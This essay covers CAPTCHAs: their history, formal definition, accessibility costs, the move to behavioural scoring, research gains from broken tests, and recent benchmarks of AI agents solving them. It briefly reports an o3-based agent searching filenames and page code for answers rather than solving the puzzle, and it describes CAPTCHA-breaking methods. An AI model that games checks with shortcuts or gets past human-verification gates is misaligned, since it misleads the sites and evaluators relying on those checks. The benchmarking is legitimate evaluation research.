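Watt thought a machine judge would need a good deal of common sense to tell people from programs. Engineers developed the CAPTCHA in the same years, but its judge has no common sense. A server sets a task whose answer it already knows and lets the visitor in if their answer matches.

In 1996, the computer scientist Moni Naor suggested in *Verification of a human in the loop* that a web service should make each visitor solve a problem that is easy for people but that the best known programs often get wrong. Engineers at the search engine AltaVista built the first practical version. AltaVista let anyone submit web addresses for its index, and some people used programs to submit huge numbers of pages to push a topic up the rankings. Andrei Broder, one of the inventors, said in 2002 that the test had cut these submissions by more than 95%.

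A group at Carnegie Mellon University introduced the name CAPTCHA in 2000, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". The group avoided "reverse Turing test" because people already used that term for the game in which humans pose as machines. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) illustrates the need for such a test with a 1999 online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote for their own universities. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other school had fewer than 1,000.

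### How the gate works

AltaVista's patent, *Method for selectively restricting access to computer systems* (Lillibridge, Abadi and colleagues, 2001), describes the procedure. The server picks a random string of about eight characters. It draws them in random fonts, stretches them, crowds some together and lays the string over a confusing background such as a maze. The visitor has about five minutes to type the characters, and the server compares the answer with the original string, ignoring case.

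The server doesn't have to store the answer. Along with the picture, it sends a code, H(S, T, Q, MS), where S is the correct string, T the time, Q the visitor's request and MS a secret that only the server knows. H is a cryptographic hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The visitor's browser sends the code back with T, Q and the typed guess, A. The server then computes H(A, T, Q, MS) and accepts the visitor if the two codes match, which in practice happens only if A is the correct string. A program can't check its guesses without the server because it lacks the secret, and it can't reuse a solved picture for a different request because the code depends on the request.

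The server that sets a CAPTCHA may be unable to pass it. The server starts with a string and turns it into a picture with a few simple drawing operations. The visitor has to recover the string from the picture, which no program of the time could do reliably. Similarly, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard.

A CAPTCHA program must be able to produce endless new examples together with their answers, which restricts the choice of task. Von Ahn and colleagues wanted a CAPTCHA based on understanding text, since people with impaired sight or hearing can't use one based on pictures or sounds. But they noted that programs were about equally good at writing text and at understanding it. So a server that could write sensible paragraphs for such a test would probably face programs that could recognise them.

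### The formal definition

The 2003 definition has one condition about people and another about programs. A test is (α, β)-human executable if at least a share α of the population passes it with probability greater than β. If α is 0.95 and β is 0.9, at least 95% of people must each have a more than 90% chance of passing. Von Ahn and colleagues set no minimum for either number. They wanted most people to pass nearly every time and pointed out that only measurement can establish whether people do.

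The condition about programs relies on a hard AI problem. An AI problem is a set of questions with correct answers and a rule for drawing questions at random. It is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program can answer a question correctly with probability δ or more within time τ, and AI researchers agree that such a program would be hard to find. A test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if it is (α, β)-human executable and any program that passes it with probability greater than η could be used to solve a (δ, τ)-hard problem. Defeating the test would therefore advance AI.

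A problem is "hard" here if experts believe it is at the time. Von Ahn and colleagues count the human brain as a program, so they explain that nobody could prove that programs can't pass a test that people can. They compare the assumption that a problem is hard to the one behind much encryption, that nobody can factor very large numbers quickly. The assumption behind a CAPTCHA has to hold for only a few minutes, whereas an encrypted message may have to stay secret for years.

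With distorted words, the link between the test and the problem is immediate, because passing the test means reading the word. The link is weaker in another of the group's designs, which shows two pictures and asks whether one is a distorted copy of the other. Someone with a program that passes this test could use it to identify a distorted picture, by comparing the picture with all N originals and choosing at random among the apparent matches. Von Ahn and colleagues prove that this works with a probability of at least

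η ÷ (1 + 2N(1 − η)).

For 1,000 originals and a program that passes 99% of the time, the guaranteed figure is 0.99 ÷ 21, or less than 5%, because even rare false matches add up over a thousand comparisons. The theorem therefore guarantees only a very poor picture recogniser, even from a program that almost always passes the test.

The definition also requires the test's code and data to be public, with only the random choices for each visitor kept hidden. This rules out a test that depends on a secret collection of labelled photographs, because anyone who obtained the collection could pass without any progress in AI.

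If people pass a test more often than programs do, the server can widen the gap by repeating it. For example, if a person passes 90% of the time and a program 10%, requiring at least two correct answers out of three admits the person 97.2% of the time and the program 2.8%. To keep the chances of rejecting a person and of admitting a program both below ε, the number of rounds has to grow roughly as ln(1/ε) ÷ (β − η)², where β is the pass rate for people and η the rate for programs. Halving the gap between them therefore quadruples the number of rounds. Repetition doesn't help if programs do as well as people, and it makes the test worse if they do better.

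### Two kinds of error

A CAPTCHA can wrongly refuse people or admit programs. Its overall accuracy can be misleading, because real traffic rarely has equal numbers of each. Suppose 1,000 people and 100,000 programs visit a site whose CAPTCHA admits 90% of people and 1% of programs. The CAPTCHA is right about 99% of the time, but it admits 1,000 programs and 900 people.

In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) paid 1,400 people on Amazon's crowd-work site to solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds they had found on popular websites. They compared the results with those of the best published automated attacks.

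| Task | Human time | Human accuracy | Program time | Program accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 s | 50–84% | under 1 s | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 s | 71–85% | 1.4 s | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA pictures | 15–26 s | 81% | 17.5 s | 85% |
| hCaptcha pictures | 18–32 s | 71–81% | 14.9 s | 98% |

By these figures, programs pass every type of test more often than people do. The comparison is rough because the program results come from separate studies, some using older versions of the tests. The human figures for distorted text measure how often people who saw the same picture typed the same answer, and they rise to 73–93% when capitalization is ignored. The checkbox figures match the share of people Google let through without a picture task, so they reflect Google's decisions more than people's mistakes. The picture tasks allow the clearest comparison, and people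 got about one in five of them wrong.

People were also slower when a CAPTCHA interrupted another task. Half the participants in the main study thought they were testing account-creation forms, and they took 27% longer on average than those who knew they were there to solve CAPTCHAs. Solving time rose by about 0.09 seconds per year of age, so a 70-year-old would take nearly four seconds longer than a 30-year-old. In a follow-up, 174 of 574 people (30%) gave up before finishing ten CAPTCHAs for small pay, so a shop that uses only one shouldn't expect to lose that share of its customers.

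In *Dazed & Confused*, Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023) added Google's reCAPTCHA v2 to a page for creating accounts and recovering passwords at their university, the University of California, Irvine. Over 13 months, they timed more than 3,600 users who didn't know they were in an experiment. In a survey afterwards, 40% called the picture version annoying, compared with under 10% for the checkbox. The researchers estimate that people have spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA v2, over 512 billion sessions. The number of sessions seems to be extrapolated from a 2010 report of 100 million daily users, so the total hours are only a rough guide.

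They conclude that reCAPTCHA v2 has "an immense cost and no security" and that websites should stop using it. But a CAPTCHA can be useful without stopping every program. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the original premise as economic, with a task that takes a person little effort but is expensive for anyone registering accounts at machine speed. AltaVista's inventors likewise hoped to reduce abuse to "a manageable trickle". This defence weakens as programs improve. If a program can solve the puzzle faster than a person, much of the burden falls on the people the site wants to admit.

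### People who can't do the task

Average pass rates don't show that some people fail every time. A sighted person who misreads one picture can try another, but a blind person can't read any of them, so repeating the test doesn't help. A test can exclude a whole group and still meet the formal definition's condition about people if the group makes up less than 1 − α of the population.

*Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft by a working group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, explains why the usual remedies fall short. Web designers normally add a written description to a picture so that a blind person's screen-reading software can read it aloud, but a description of a CAPTCHA would give programs the answer. Sites offer distorted speech instead. In an early trial of Hotmail's version, none of the four listeners, all with good hearing, could understand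 it. People who are both deaf and blind can use neither the picture nor the speech. Arithmetic puzzles exclude people with dyscalculia, a difficulty with numbers, and most text tests assume that the visitor reads English.

Audio tests aren't especially secure either. The W3C draft cites a University of Maryland study in which a program solved Google's audio test 90% of the time using Google's own speech recognition. The draft also reports that reCAPTCHA v2 had begun to refuse some visitors the audio version, telling them that their computer or network might be sending automated queries. Google was presumably trying to admit fewer programs, but the refusals also shut out people who relied on the audio version.

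### From puzzles to scores

By 2014 programs could read distorted text with over 99% accuracy, and that year Google introduced reCAPTCHA v2 with its "I'm not a robot" checkbox. Ticking the box proves very little, so Google's software also examines signals including mouse movements, cookies, browser settings and installed plug-ins, and sets a picture task only if the result looks suspicious. Version 3, released in 2018, sets no task. It gives the website a score for each visitor, and the site's owner decides how to treat visitors with low scores. A stricter cut-off keeps out more programs but also turns away more people.

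Scoring relies on programs doing the same things as people in a different way, whereas a puzzle relies on something programs can't do. Agrawal, Rmus and Hardy, in *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents*, argue that AI systems now match people's answers on many tasks but reach them by measurably different processes. Their company, Roundtable, works on detecting such systems, so it has a commercial interest in the claim. The claim is still plausible, because an AI system that clicks on the correct pictures may move the pointer in a way no person would.

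A scoring system of this kind isn't a CAPTCHA under the 2003 definition, because its security depends on keeping the method secret. It isn't based on a hard AI problem, and outsiders can't easily measure its errors. When Searles, Prapty and Tsudik asked for large-scale reCAPTCHA data, Google's legal team refused. This is a very pure case of pass/fail use. The provider has good reason not to explain a low score, since doing so would help the makers of unwanted programs, but people the system wrongly refuses don't learn what to change.

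Scoring spares most visitors any effort, which the W3C draft describes as a benefit for disabled people, but it can also penalise unusual behaviour. The draft reports that navigating by keyboard, as many disabled people do, often led Google's reCAPTCHA v2 to set a picture task, and that private browsing or blocked cookies could do the same. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues cite a survey of 15.2 million sites with CAPTCHAs in which reCAPTCHA accounted for 97.3%, so a person whose habits look suspicious to Google may have difficulty across much of the web.

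Other methods check the visitor's device. In a scheme from the web-infrastructure company Cloudflare, the visitor unlocks a security key or phone, often with a fingerprint, and the device proves cryptographically that a known manufacturer made it. The website doesn't learn who the visitor is. With Privacy Pass, a visitor solves one CAPTCHA and receives tokens to use for later challenges. Websites can check these tokens but can't trace them back to the person.

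Google has also returned to checks that require visitors to do something. According to Kaspersky's *AI beat CAPTCHA. What's next?*, Google began testing a check in June 2026 in which visitors film themselves making hand gestures while software tracks 21 points on the hand. People who can't make the gestures, don't have a camera or don't want to turn it on will need an alternative.

CAPTCHA puzzles still stop some programs. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes an account of one of Anthropic's most powerful Claude models, which spent so long looking for the odd shape in a set that the challenge expired. But a site that blocks such a model may be turning away a program that a customer sent.

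### Human or program, welcome or unwelcome

AltaVista's inventors wanted to refuse automated agents "operating on behalf of users". They said that agents sent spam and copied databases, and that advertisements shown to agents were worthless. Since nearly all unwanted visitors were programs and nearly all customers visited the site themselves, a site could decide whom to admit by testing whether a visitor was human.

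That shortcut always had exceptions. Spammers can pay people in "CAPTCHA farms" to solve the puzzles, so the gate correctly detects a human and still admits the spammer. Search engines' indexing programs are machines, but most sites want them to visit. AI agents have made this second kind of exception much more common, because a customer may now send an agent to compare prices or book a table. Whether a site should welcome the agent depends on its business. A restaurant gets the same booking either way, but a site funded by advertising earns nothing when an agent reads its pages.

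A site that wants to admit some agents needs to know who sent them and what they may do. *aCAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews several systems for this. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard, lets an agent sign its requests cryptographically so that the site can check which agent or operator sent them. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on it to link a shopping agent to a particular consumer and control the payment. Google has extended reCAPTCHA to score the apparent intentions of visitors that declare themselves to be agents, for instance to separate one person's assistant from ticket-scalping agents. A signature makes an operator accountable, but it doesn't show that the agent will behave well, so a site may still need to score its apparent intentions.

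Sites sometimes need to count people, and a CAPTCHA doesn't stop one person from being counted many times. The graduate-school poll would have been just as worthless if one student had voted 20,000 times by hand, passing a CAPTCHA each time. Proof-of-personhood systems try to ensure that each person can register only once. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that they rely on either biometrics, such as a body scan, or a person's social connections. Neither method works for AI agents, because they have no body and an operator can copy them at almost no cost. The paper suggests identifying agents through features of the underlying model, a statement from the operator, or a deposit that the operator could lose.

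Proof of personhood can work alongside delegation to AI agents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) draws on research into both, including the "personhood credentials" that Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed in 2024 as a privacy-preserving way to show that an online user is a real person. A ticket seller could allow four tickets per credential, whether a person or an agent makes the purchase. But a credential can't show that a person is at the keyboard, because its owner could lend or sell it. A site that needs a human present, such as one running an online exam, would need another check.

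A few sites are meant for AI agents, so they have the opposite problem of keeping people out. Moltbook is a social network where agents post and vote, and Xu and colleagues found no mechanism to stop a person from posing as one. Several developers have built tests that are easy for machines and hard for people, such as computing a cryptographic hash within a time limit. Xu and colleagues object that a ten-line script can pass these tests, so passing proves only that the visitor is automated.

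Their own test requires a visitor to act, reason and remember, all within a time limit τ chosen so that

AI response time ≪ τ ≪ human response time.

The visitor receives instructions in ordinary language and has to send a series of requests in the right order, using information from earlier rounds. A simple script can't understand the instructions, and a person reads them too slowly to pass. Xu and colleagues tested real agents but simulated the human participants, so the evidence that people fail is indirect. A person could also get around the test by having an agent take it and then writing the posts themselves, the reverse of a CAPTCHA farm.

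Browser Use, which makes software for web-browsing agents, tried a challenge on its sign-up page that was meant to admit only agents. Secilmis describes it in *Prove You Are a Robot* as a math problem about two trains and a bird, written with scrambled capitals and stray punctuation. By August 2026 the company had retired the challenge. It now tells most customers to create an access key themselves and give it to their agent.

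## What AI research gained from CAPTCHAs that were solved

A program that solves a CAPTCHA may give AI researchers a useful method, even though websites can no longer rely on that test. The CAPTCHA's inventors counted on this. Between 2003 and 2017, several groups tried to write programs that could read distorted text, some specifically to find out what machine vision couldn't yet do.

### The win-win argument

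Von Ahn and colleagues made the argument in the same 2003 paper that defined the CAPTCHA. Laid out as premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. Anyone with a program that reliably passes the CAPTCHA can use it to solve a particular AI problem.
2. Nobody has solved that problem yet.
3. A solution would be useful for more than getting past the CAPTCHA.
4. Therefore either no program passes and websites have a working test, or some program passes and its maker has solved a useful AI problem.

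The third premise distinguishes CAPTCHAs from most cryptography. A fast way to factor large numbers would mainly help people who want to break codes, but a program that recognised distorted pictures could help a museum curator identify the painting in a photograph. Von Ahn and colleagues also saw value in stating AI problems precisely, because researchers had eventually solved most problems that were precisely stated and publicised, such as chess. They even hoped malicious programmers would end up advancing the field.

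The argument also assumes, without saying so, that a program solves the CAPTCHA and that its method is shared. A spammer who keeps the method secret or pays people to solve the test contributes nothing to research. The first premise was uncertain too. Von Ahn and colleagues admitted that they had no proof of it for the distorted-word test that Yahoo was using, so a program might pass that test and still be unable to read words distorted in other ways.

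### Words in clutter

Yahoo's EZ-Gimpy test showed one distorted English word on a messy background. A harder version, Gimpy, showed ten words in overlapping pairs and required the user to identify any three. Mori and Malik, in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (2003), used both tests to study how a program can recognise objects in a crowded scene. The clutter suited their research because the tests' designers had meant it to confuse programs. The code was public, so they could generate as many test images as they wanted.

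The program compared shapes. For a sample of points along the edges in an image, it recorded roughly how many other edge points lay in each direction and at each distance. Two copies of a letter give similar records even if one is stretched. One version found likely letters, joined them into dictionary words, and identified 158 of 191 EZ-Gimpy words (83%). Another matched whole words and identified 176 (92%).

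The whole-word version found three correct words in 33% of Gimpy images, at least two in 75% and at least one in 92%. Mori and Malik tried only 24 images, so these rates are rough. They point out that a program with a 70% chance of getting each word right would get all three only 34% of the time (0.7³).

They traced the fault to reading letter by letter. When they cut letter-sized patches out of Gimpy images, even a person could hardly tell which letters the patches contained, although the whole words were clear. In heavy clutter the parts of an object are ambiguous, and a program needs the whole object to identify them.

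That lesson applies well beyond CAPTCHAs, but the method came from earlier research. Malik and others had already used the same kind of shape matching on handwritten digits and three-dimensional objects. Mori and Malik extended it and tested it on a difficult problem. Their whole-word approach relied on short dictionaries, of 561 words for EZ-Gimpy and 411 for Gimpy, so it would have been little use against random strings of letters.

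### Finding the letters and naming them

In *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (2004), the Microsoft researchers Chellapilla and Simard explicitly looked for tasks that people did better than machine learning. ("Human interaction proof" is another name for a CAPTCHA.) Programs had been able to read clean printed text for about ten years but still read joined-up handwriting badly, and they hoped that CAPTCHAs would help explain the difference.

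They divided the task into segmentation, which means finding where each character is, and recognition, which means naming it. For each of six commercial CAPTCHAs they wrote a simple routine to find the characters and trained a neural network to name them. If s is the share of images in which the routine finds every character, r the share of characters that the network then names correctly, and n the number of characters, then

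share of images solved = s × rⁿ.

| CAPTCHA | All characters found (s) | Each character named correctly (r) | Characters (n) | Images solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 7 | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 5 | 47.8% |
| Yahoo, second version | 58.4% | 95.2% | 5 | 45.7% |
| Yahoo, EZ-Gimpy | 56.2% | 90.3% | 4.8 | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 6.23 | 4.9% |
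| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 6.5 | 4.9% |

All six CAPTCHAs failed as security by a wide margin. Chellapilla and Simard wanted programs to succeed less than 0.01% of the time, because a program can retry after a failure with almost no effort.

They concluded that most errors came from segmentation. Their figures support this for four of the CAPTCHAs but not for Mailblocks or Register.com. At Register.com, the segmentation routine nearly always found the characters, but the network then misread at least one about half the time. The figures still show that segmentation made the difference between weak and strong CAPTCHAs. The network recognized individual characters well on all of them, but the routine seldom found every character on the two hardest.

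Segmentation is hard partly because a program has to reject every shape that isn't a character, and there are far too many of those to collect as training examples. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly as more shapes resemble characters. If 20 shapes in an image look like characters and only 8 are, there are 125,970 ways to choose 8 of them.

The following year the Microsoft group tested this diagnosis by removing segmentation from the task. In *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition*, Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) asked 44 employees of a large software company to identify distorted characters, each in its own box, and gave a neural network the same task. The network did as well as people or better in all seven experiments, which used different kinds of warping and clutter. When small ripples distorted the characters, people did well up to level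 40 on the researchers' scale and poorly from level 60, while the network was still right more than 96% of the time at level 80.

People lost their advantage over the network once both were given characters that had already been located. This is good evidence that people's advantage on real CAPTCHAs came largely from locating the characters. It doesn't show that machines had become better readers than people, because the comparison favoured the network. The network had trained on 90,000 characters for each experiment, all in one typeface, while people had no such practice, and many of the distortions were worse than any real website would use.

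Chellapilla and Simard used the finding to design a CAPTCHA with extra arcs that a program could easily mistake for pieces of letters, and Microsoft adopted a similar one for Hotmail registrations. They also proposed using such images to compare learning algorithms by how well they reject false characters. *Building segmentation based human friendly human interaction proofs* (2005), by the same four researchers as the study of single characters, recommended that future text CAPTCHAs rely on segmentation.

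### Words that software couldn't read

A CAPTCHA can also yield data before anyone solves it. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, in *reCAPTCHA* (2008), estimated that people typed more than 100 million CAPTCHAs a day, and they put some of that effort into digitising old books and newspapers. On old pages with faded ink, text-recognition software failed on about 20% of words. Their system worked as follows:

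1. Two text-recognition programs read a scanned page. The system marks a word as suspicious if the programs disagree about it or if it isn't in an English dictionary.
2. The system pairs each suspicious word with a control word, whose answer it already knows, and distorts both. The visitor has to type both and doesn't know which is which.
3. If the visitor gets the control word right, the system lets them in and counts their other answer as a vote on the suspicious word.
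4. Each person's answer counts as one vote and each program's original guess as half a vote. The system accepts a spelling once it has at least 2.5 votes, for instance from two people and one program.
5. If the first three people agree with one another and with neither program, the word becomes a control word for later visitors. If six people ask for a different word before the system has settled on a spelling, it discards the word as unreadable.

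reCAPTCHA needed only two human answers for about 68% of suspicious words. Von Ahn and colleagues tested its accuracy on 50 articles from the *New York Times* archive, containing 24,080 words. After some automatic corrections, reCAPTCHA got 99.1% of the words right, compared with 83.5% for standard text-recognition software. It made 216 errors, while the professional transcripts used for comparison originally contained 189.

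The system chose words for people to read based on where the programs had failed, so people spent little effort on words that software could already read. But it could only send people the failures it detected. The most common cause of the remaining errors was misplaced word boundaries, and sometimes both programs missed a word entirely, so it was never shown to anyone.

This design also repaired the win-win argument by ensuring that a program that solved the test would be useful. A program that solved an ordinary CAPTCHA might have learned to read only one website's artificial distortions. reCAPTCHA's control words came from real books, and both text-recognition programs had failed on them. These made up about 4% of the words in the scanned texts, so a program that could read half of them would raise the software's accuracy on those texts by a modest two percentage points.

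There is much less evidence that CAPTCHA answers also trained image-recognition systems. Von Ahn and colleagues suggested only that "perhaps" a similar method could label large numbers of pictures. Google acquired reCAPTCHA in September 2009, according to EduTech Wiki's *reCaptcha* (2013). Google's best-documented recognition system of the following years got its street-number labels from operators who typed in the numbers they saw. The papers on that suggestion and that system both predate the picture tasks of reCAPTCHA v2, so neither can confirm or refute the popular belief that people who click on traffic lights are training self-driving cars.

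### One network for the whole task

That recognition system came from Google's Street View and reCAPTCHA teams. Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues wanted to read house numbers in photographs so that Google could place buildings correctly on its maps. Earlier systems had located a number, split it into digits and read them in separate steps. *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013) describes a single network trained to do all three from the pixels.

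The network estimates how many digits the number has and what each digit is. For an image X, the probability of a particular number with n digits s₁ to sₙ is

P(s₁ … sₙ | X) = P(length is n | X) × P(s₁ | X) × … × P(sₙ | X).

In their worked example, the correct number is 175, but the edge of a door looks a little like a fourth digit. The network assigns a probability of 0.9 to the length being three and to each correct digit, so 175 gets 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The best four-digit reading, 1751, gets about 0.01 because both the extra length and the extra digit are improbable. The network doesn't need to be given the boundaries between digits.

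A neural network for reading street numbers got every digit right in 96% of the numbers in a public collection. Human operators were about 98% accurate, and the network matched them when it skipped the roughly 4% of images where its confidence was lowest. Google used it to transcribe close to 100 million street numbers. A similar network, trained on millions of CAPTCHA images, read the hardest category of reCAPTCHA text with 99.8% accuracy.

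Chellapilla and Simard had identified segmentation as the difficulty, and this network learned to segment without a hand-written routine. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed its success to depth, the number of successive layers. Accuracy on street numbers rose as they added layers, up to eleven, and enlarging a shallow network didn't have the same effect. They hypothesized that the early layers separated the digits, leaving the later ones to read them.

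Of these cases, this one comes closest to the second half of the win-win argument, because the method that defeated the CAPTCHA also solved a useful problem. But the CAPTCHA did not prompt the advance. Google first built the network for maps, then tried it on CAPTCHAs to see whether it worked on other text, and the results confirmed that the method was general.

### Accuracy without flexibility

A network can read a CAPTCHA almost perfectly and still fail on slightly different images. In *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA*, the AI company Vicarious (2017) reported that networks like Goodfellow's generalised poorly to small changes in letter spacing, which hardly trouble people. *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* (2017) also found that CAPTCHA-reading networks were very accurate but brittle. It addressed this by improving the program that generated the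 training images.

*A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* (George, Lehrach and colleagues, 2017) describes the recursive cortical network, a system from the company Vicarious whose structure drew on research into the brain. The network represents an object's outline separately from its surface, and objects separately from the background. It looks for the combination of letters that best explains the image, so it can treat part of an A as hidden behind a B. It segments and recognizes the letters in one calculation, with no rules written for a particular CAPTCHA.

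A single model solved 66.6% of reCAPTCHA images, 64.4% of those from the supplier BotDetect, 57.4% from Yahoo and 57.1% from PayPal. People scored 87.4% on reCAPTCHA, according to Inside Science's *Robots Break Popular ‘I Am Not a Robot’ Tests* (2017). On a benchmark of text in photographs, the model used 300 times less training data than deep neural networks and outperformed them.

George's team reached 66.6% accuracy on reCAPTCHA, which looks like a step back from Google's 99.8% if accuracy is the only measure, although the two teams used different images. The 2003 definition of a solved problem is also incomplete. It covers how often a program answers correctly and how long it takes, but not how many examples it needed or what happens when the images change. George told Jefferson Public Radio (2017) that CAPTCHAs were "just a natural test" for a system meant to work like the brain. To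 use them as that test, his team had to measure things that no website would, such as the effect of moving the letters apart.

*From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli, 2020) described AI as "incredibly narrow", with every new task requiring its own labelled data or enormous computation, and argued for brain-like structure. That argument has held up less well than the description, because developers have since built general-purpose models that handle many tasks, mostly by training larger networks on more data.

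### Shortcuts

Many automated attacks solved CAPTCHAs without solving any general problem. *The end is nigh*, a study of such attacks, divides earlier ones into those that used information unrelated to the distortion, such as a limited list of possible words, and those that exploited a weakness in how one website distorted text. One carefully tuned attack worked very well on the 2011 version of reCAPTCHA but did not work on other tests with similar distortions. George made the same complaint to WGBH in *AI model fundamentally cracks CAPTCHAs, scientists say* (2017), adding that a website could easily block such attacks with slight changes.

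Even the more instructive studies relied partly on shortcuts. EZ-Gimpy always printed its letters in black, which made them easier to find. Its dictionary was so small that a program guessing words at random would pass about once in 600 attempts, well above Chellapilla and Simard's limit of one in 10,000. Chellapilla and Simard didn't use the dictionary, but they wrote a separate segmentation routine for each CAPTCHA.

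These cases show that "the problem" is ambiguous in the win-win argument. If it means reading the images that one website produces, anyone who passes the test has solved it, but the solution may be useless elsewhere. If it means reading distorted text in general, a solution would be useful, but a program can pass the test without one. The argument works only if both premises refer to the same problem. For most text CAPTCHAs they didn't, so there was a third possible outcome, in which the website lost its test and research gained nothing.

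Secrecy could also limit what researchers learned from a solved CAPTCHA. Vicarious announced in 2013 that it could solve CAPTCHAs but didn't publish the details until 2017, and until then other researchers could learn little from its success rates. By the time of the announcement, von Ahn had received as many as 50 such claims in a decade, according to Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*. Yann LeCun, a neural-network researcher then at New York University, told the magazine that other groups had published impressive results on benchmarks that anyone could use for comparison.

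### Unpaid work

reCAPTCHA's critics object that it took labour from people without paying them. In its first year people solved more than 1.2 billion of its CAPTCHAs and deciphered 440 million words, the equivalent of about 17,600 books. At the average of 13 seconds each, that is more than four million hours. Von Ahn and colleagues calculated that professional transcribers would have needed a full-time workforce of over 1,500 to keep up with the rate the system had reached. And Yong (2008), in *Using our powers for good*, reported that most of the people helping had no idea they were doing so.

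Von Ahn and colleagues answered the complaint about time by showing that typing reCAPTCHA's two English words took people no longer than typing the random characters in a conventional CAPTCHA (13.06 seconds on average, against 13.51). They also reported that users complained less after a site switched to reCAPTCHA, partly because some liked helping to digitise books.

This doesn't resolve the complaint about consent. People who wanted an email account couldn't decline to transcribe, and few knew they were transcribing anything. It also doesn't settle who should profit, a question that became more pressing when Google took over what had been a university project. Google had operators transcribe street numbers as a job, which involved much the same kind of typing.

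The defence also assumes that the website needs visitors to type the text for security. In 2013, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that distorted text had lost much of its value as a test in itself, and that reCAPTCHA increasingly used it to observe how visitors behaved. A website could still have a security reason to show people a puzzle, but the puzzle no longer had to make them transcribe a book.

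## CAPTCHAs as a test of where AI agents fail

In 2025 and 2026 researchers began using CAPTCHAs to test AI agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent receives a screenshot, responds with a click, drag or typed text, and receives the next screenshot. To solve a modern CAPTCHA, it has to recognize what the picture shows, find the relevant part, plan its moves and carry them out accurately. Researchers who record every screenshot and action can often trace a failure to one of these steps.

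Earlier tests of web agents mostly left CAPTCHAs out. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that the builders of several well-known benchmarks discarded pages with CAPTCHAs, which made agents look more capable than they would be on a ticket site or a login page. A single CAPTCHA can end a long task that an agent was otherwise doing well. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a general-purpose screen agent, therefore introduces a small CAPTCHA test. Its eight categories show which abilities a model lacks, and it is short enough to rerun routinely.

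### The first scores

Open CaptchaWorld has 225 puzzles of 20 types, such as dragging a jigsaw piece into place, clicking icons in a given order and adding up dice. Luo and colleagues left out distorted text because simple programs could already read it. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40.0%, and agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved 25.0%. The agents' scores are rough because each agent went through the 20 types only once. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 5%, so each puzzle was probably worth five points.

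Luo and colleagues describe three ways o3 failed. When asked to place a dot at the end of a path, it interpreted the task correctly but kept clicking near the middle of the picture. On the sliding puzzle, it identified the required action but couldn't work out the exact distance. On a task that required matching a number of objects, it ignored the picture and searched the image filenames and the page's code for clues.

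The third failure was possible only because the agents could read the page's code as well as look at it. They ran on software from Browser Use, in which a language model often acts by choosing from a numbered list of buttons and links. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue that this setup can't handle some puzzles that need fine control. They cite another benchmark on which every Browser Use agent scored zero on 6 of 18 puzzle types. The software connecting the model to the page may therefore have caused some of o3's failures, which made up 60% of its attempts.

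### Changing one condition at a time

Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL* (short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification"), released a benchmark in June 2026 that separates the causes of failure more carefully. It has ten families of puzzle in four groups:

- recognising things and selecting them in order (distorted text, icons, objects in photographs)
- aligning pieces precisely (sliders, jigsaws, missing patches)
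- restoring a scrambled picture or rearranging a board
- reasoning about arithmetic or categories

The researchers then change one condition while keeping the puzzle family the same. They can put the puzzle in a realistic web page with decoy buttons. For five families, they can make the puzzle itself harder, for example by demanding more precise alignment. For eight families, they can also count an attempt as a success only if the answer is correct and the record of the agent's actions supports it.

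Song and colleagues tested eight models, and the table shows the five strongest. The "normal" figures in the fourth column are averages of the published scores for the same five families.

| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Normal → hard (five families) | Answer only → actions checked (eight families) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 97.8% → 62.0% | 88.0% → 23.8% |
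| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 73.7% → 24.0% | 71.3% → 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 79.2% → 37.0% | 65.8% → 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 47.0% → 9.0% | 51.0% → 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 32.6% → 6.0% | 29.6% → 5.0% |

Clutter lowered scores much less than harder puzzles did. GPT-5.4's average barely changed, but its scores on some types of puzzle changed a lot. On the cluttered page, its score for rearranging a board fell from 61.5% to 26%, while its score for aligning a slider rose from 68.5% to 100%. Decoy buttons have no obvious way of making a slider easier to align, so small differences between the columns are weak evidence.

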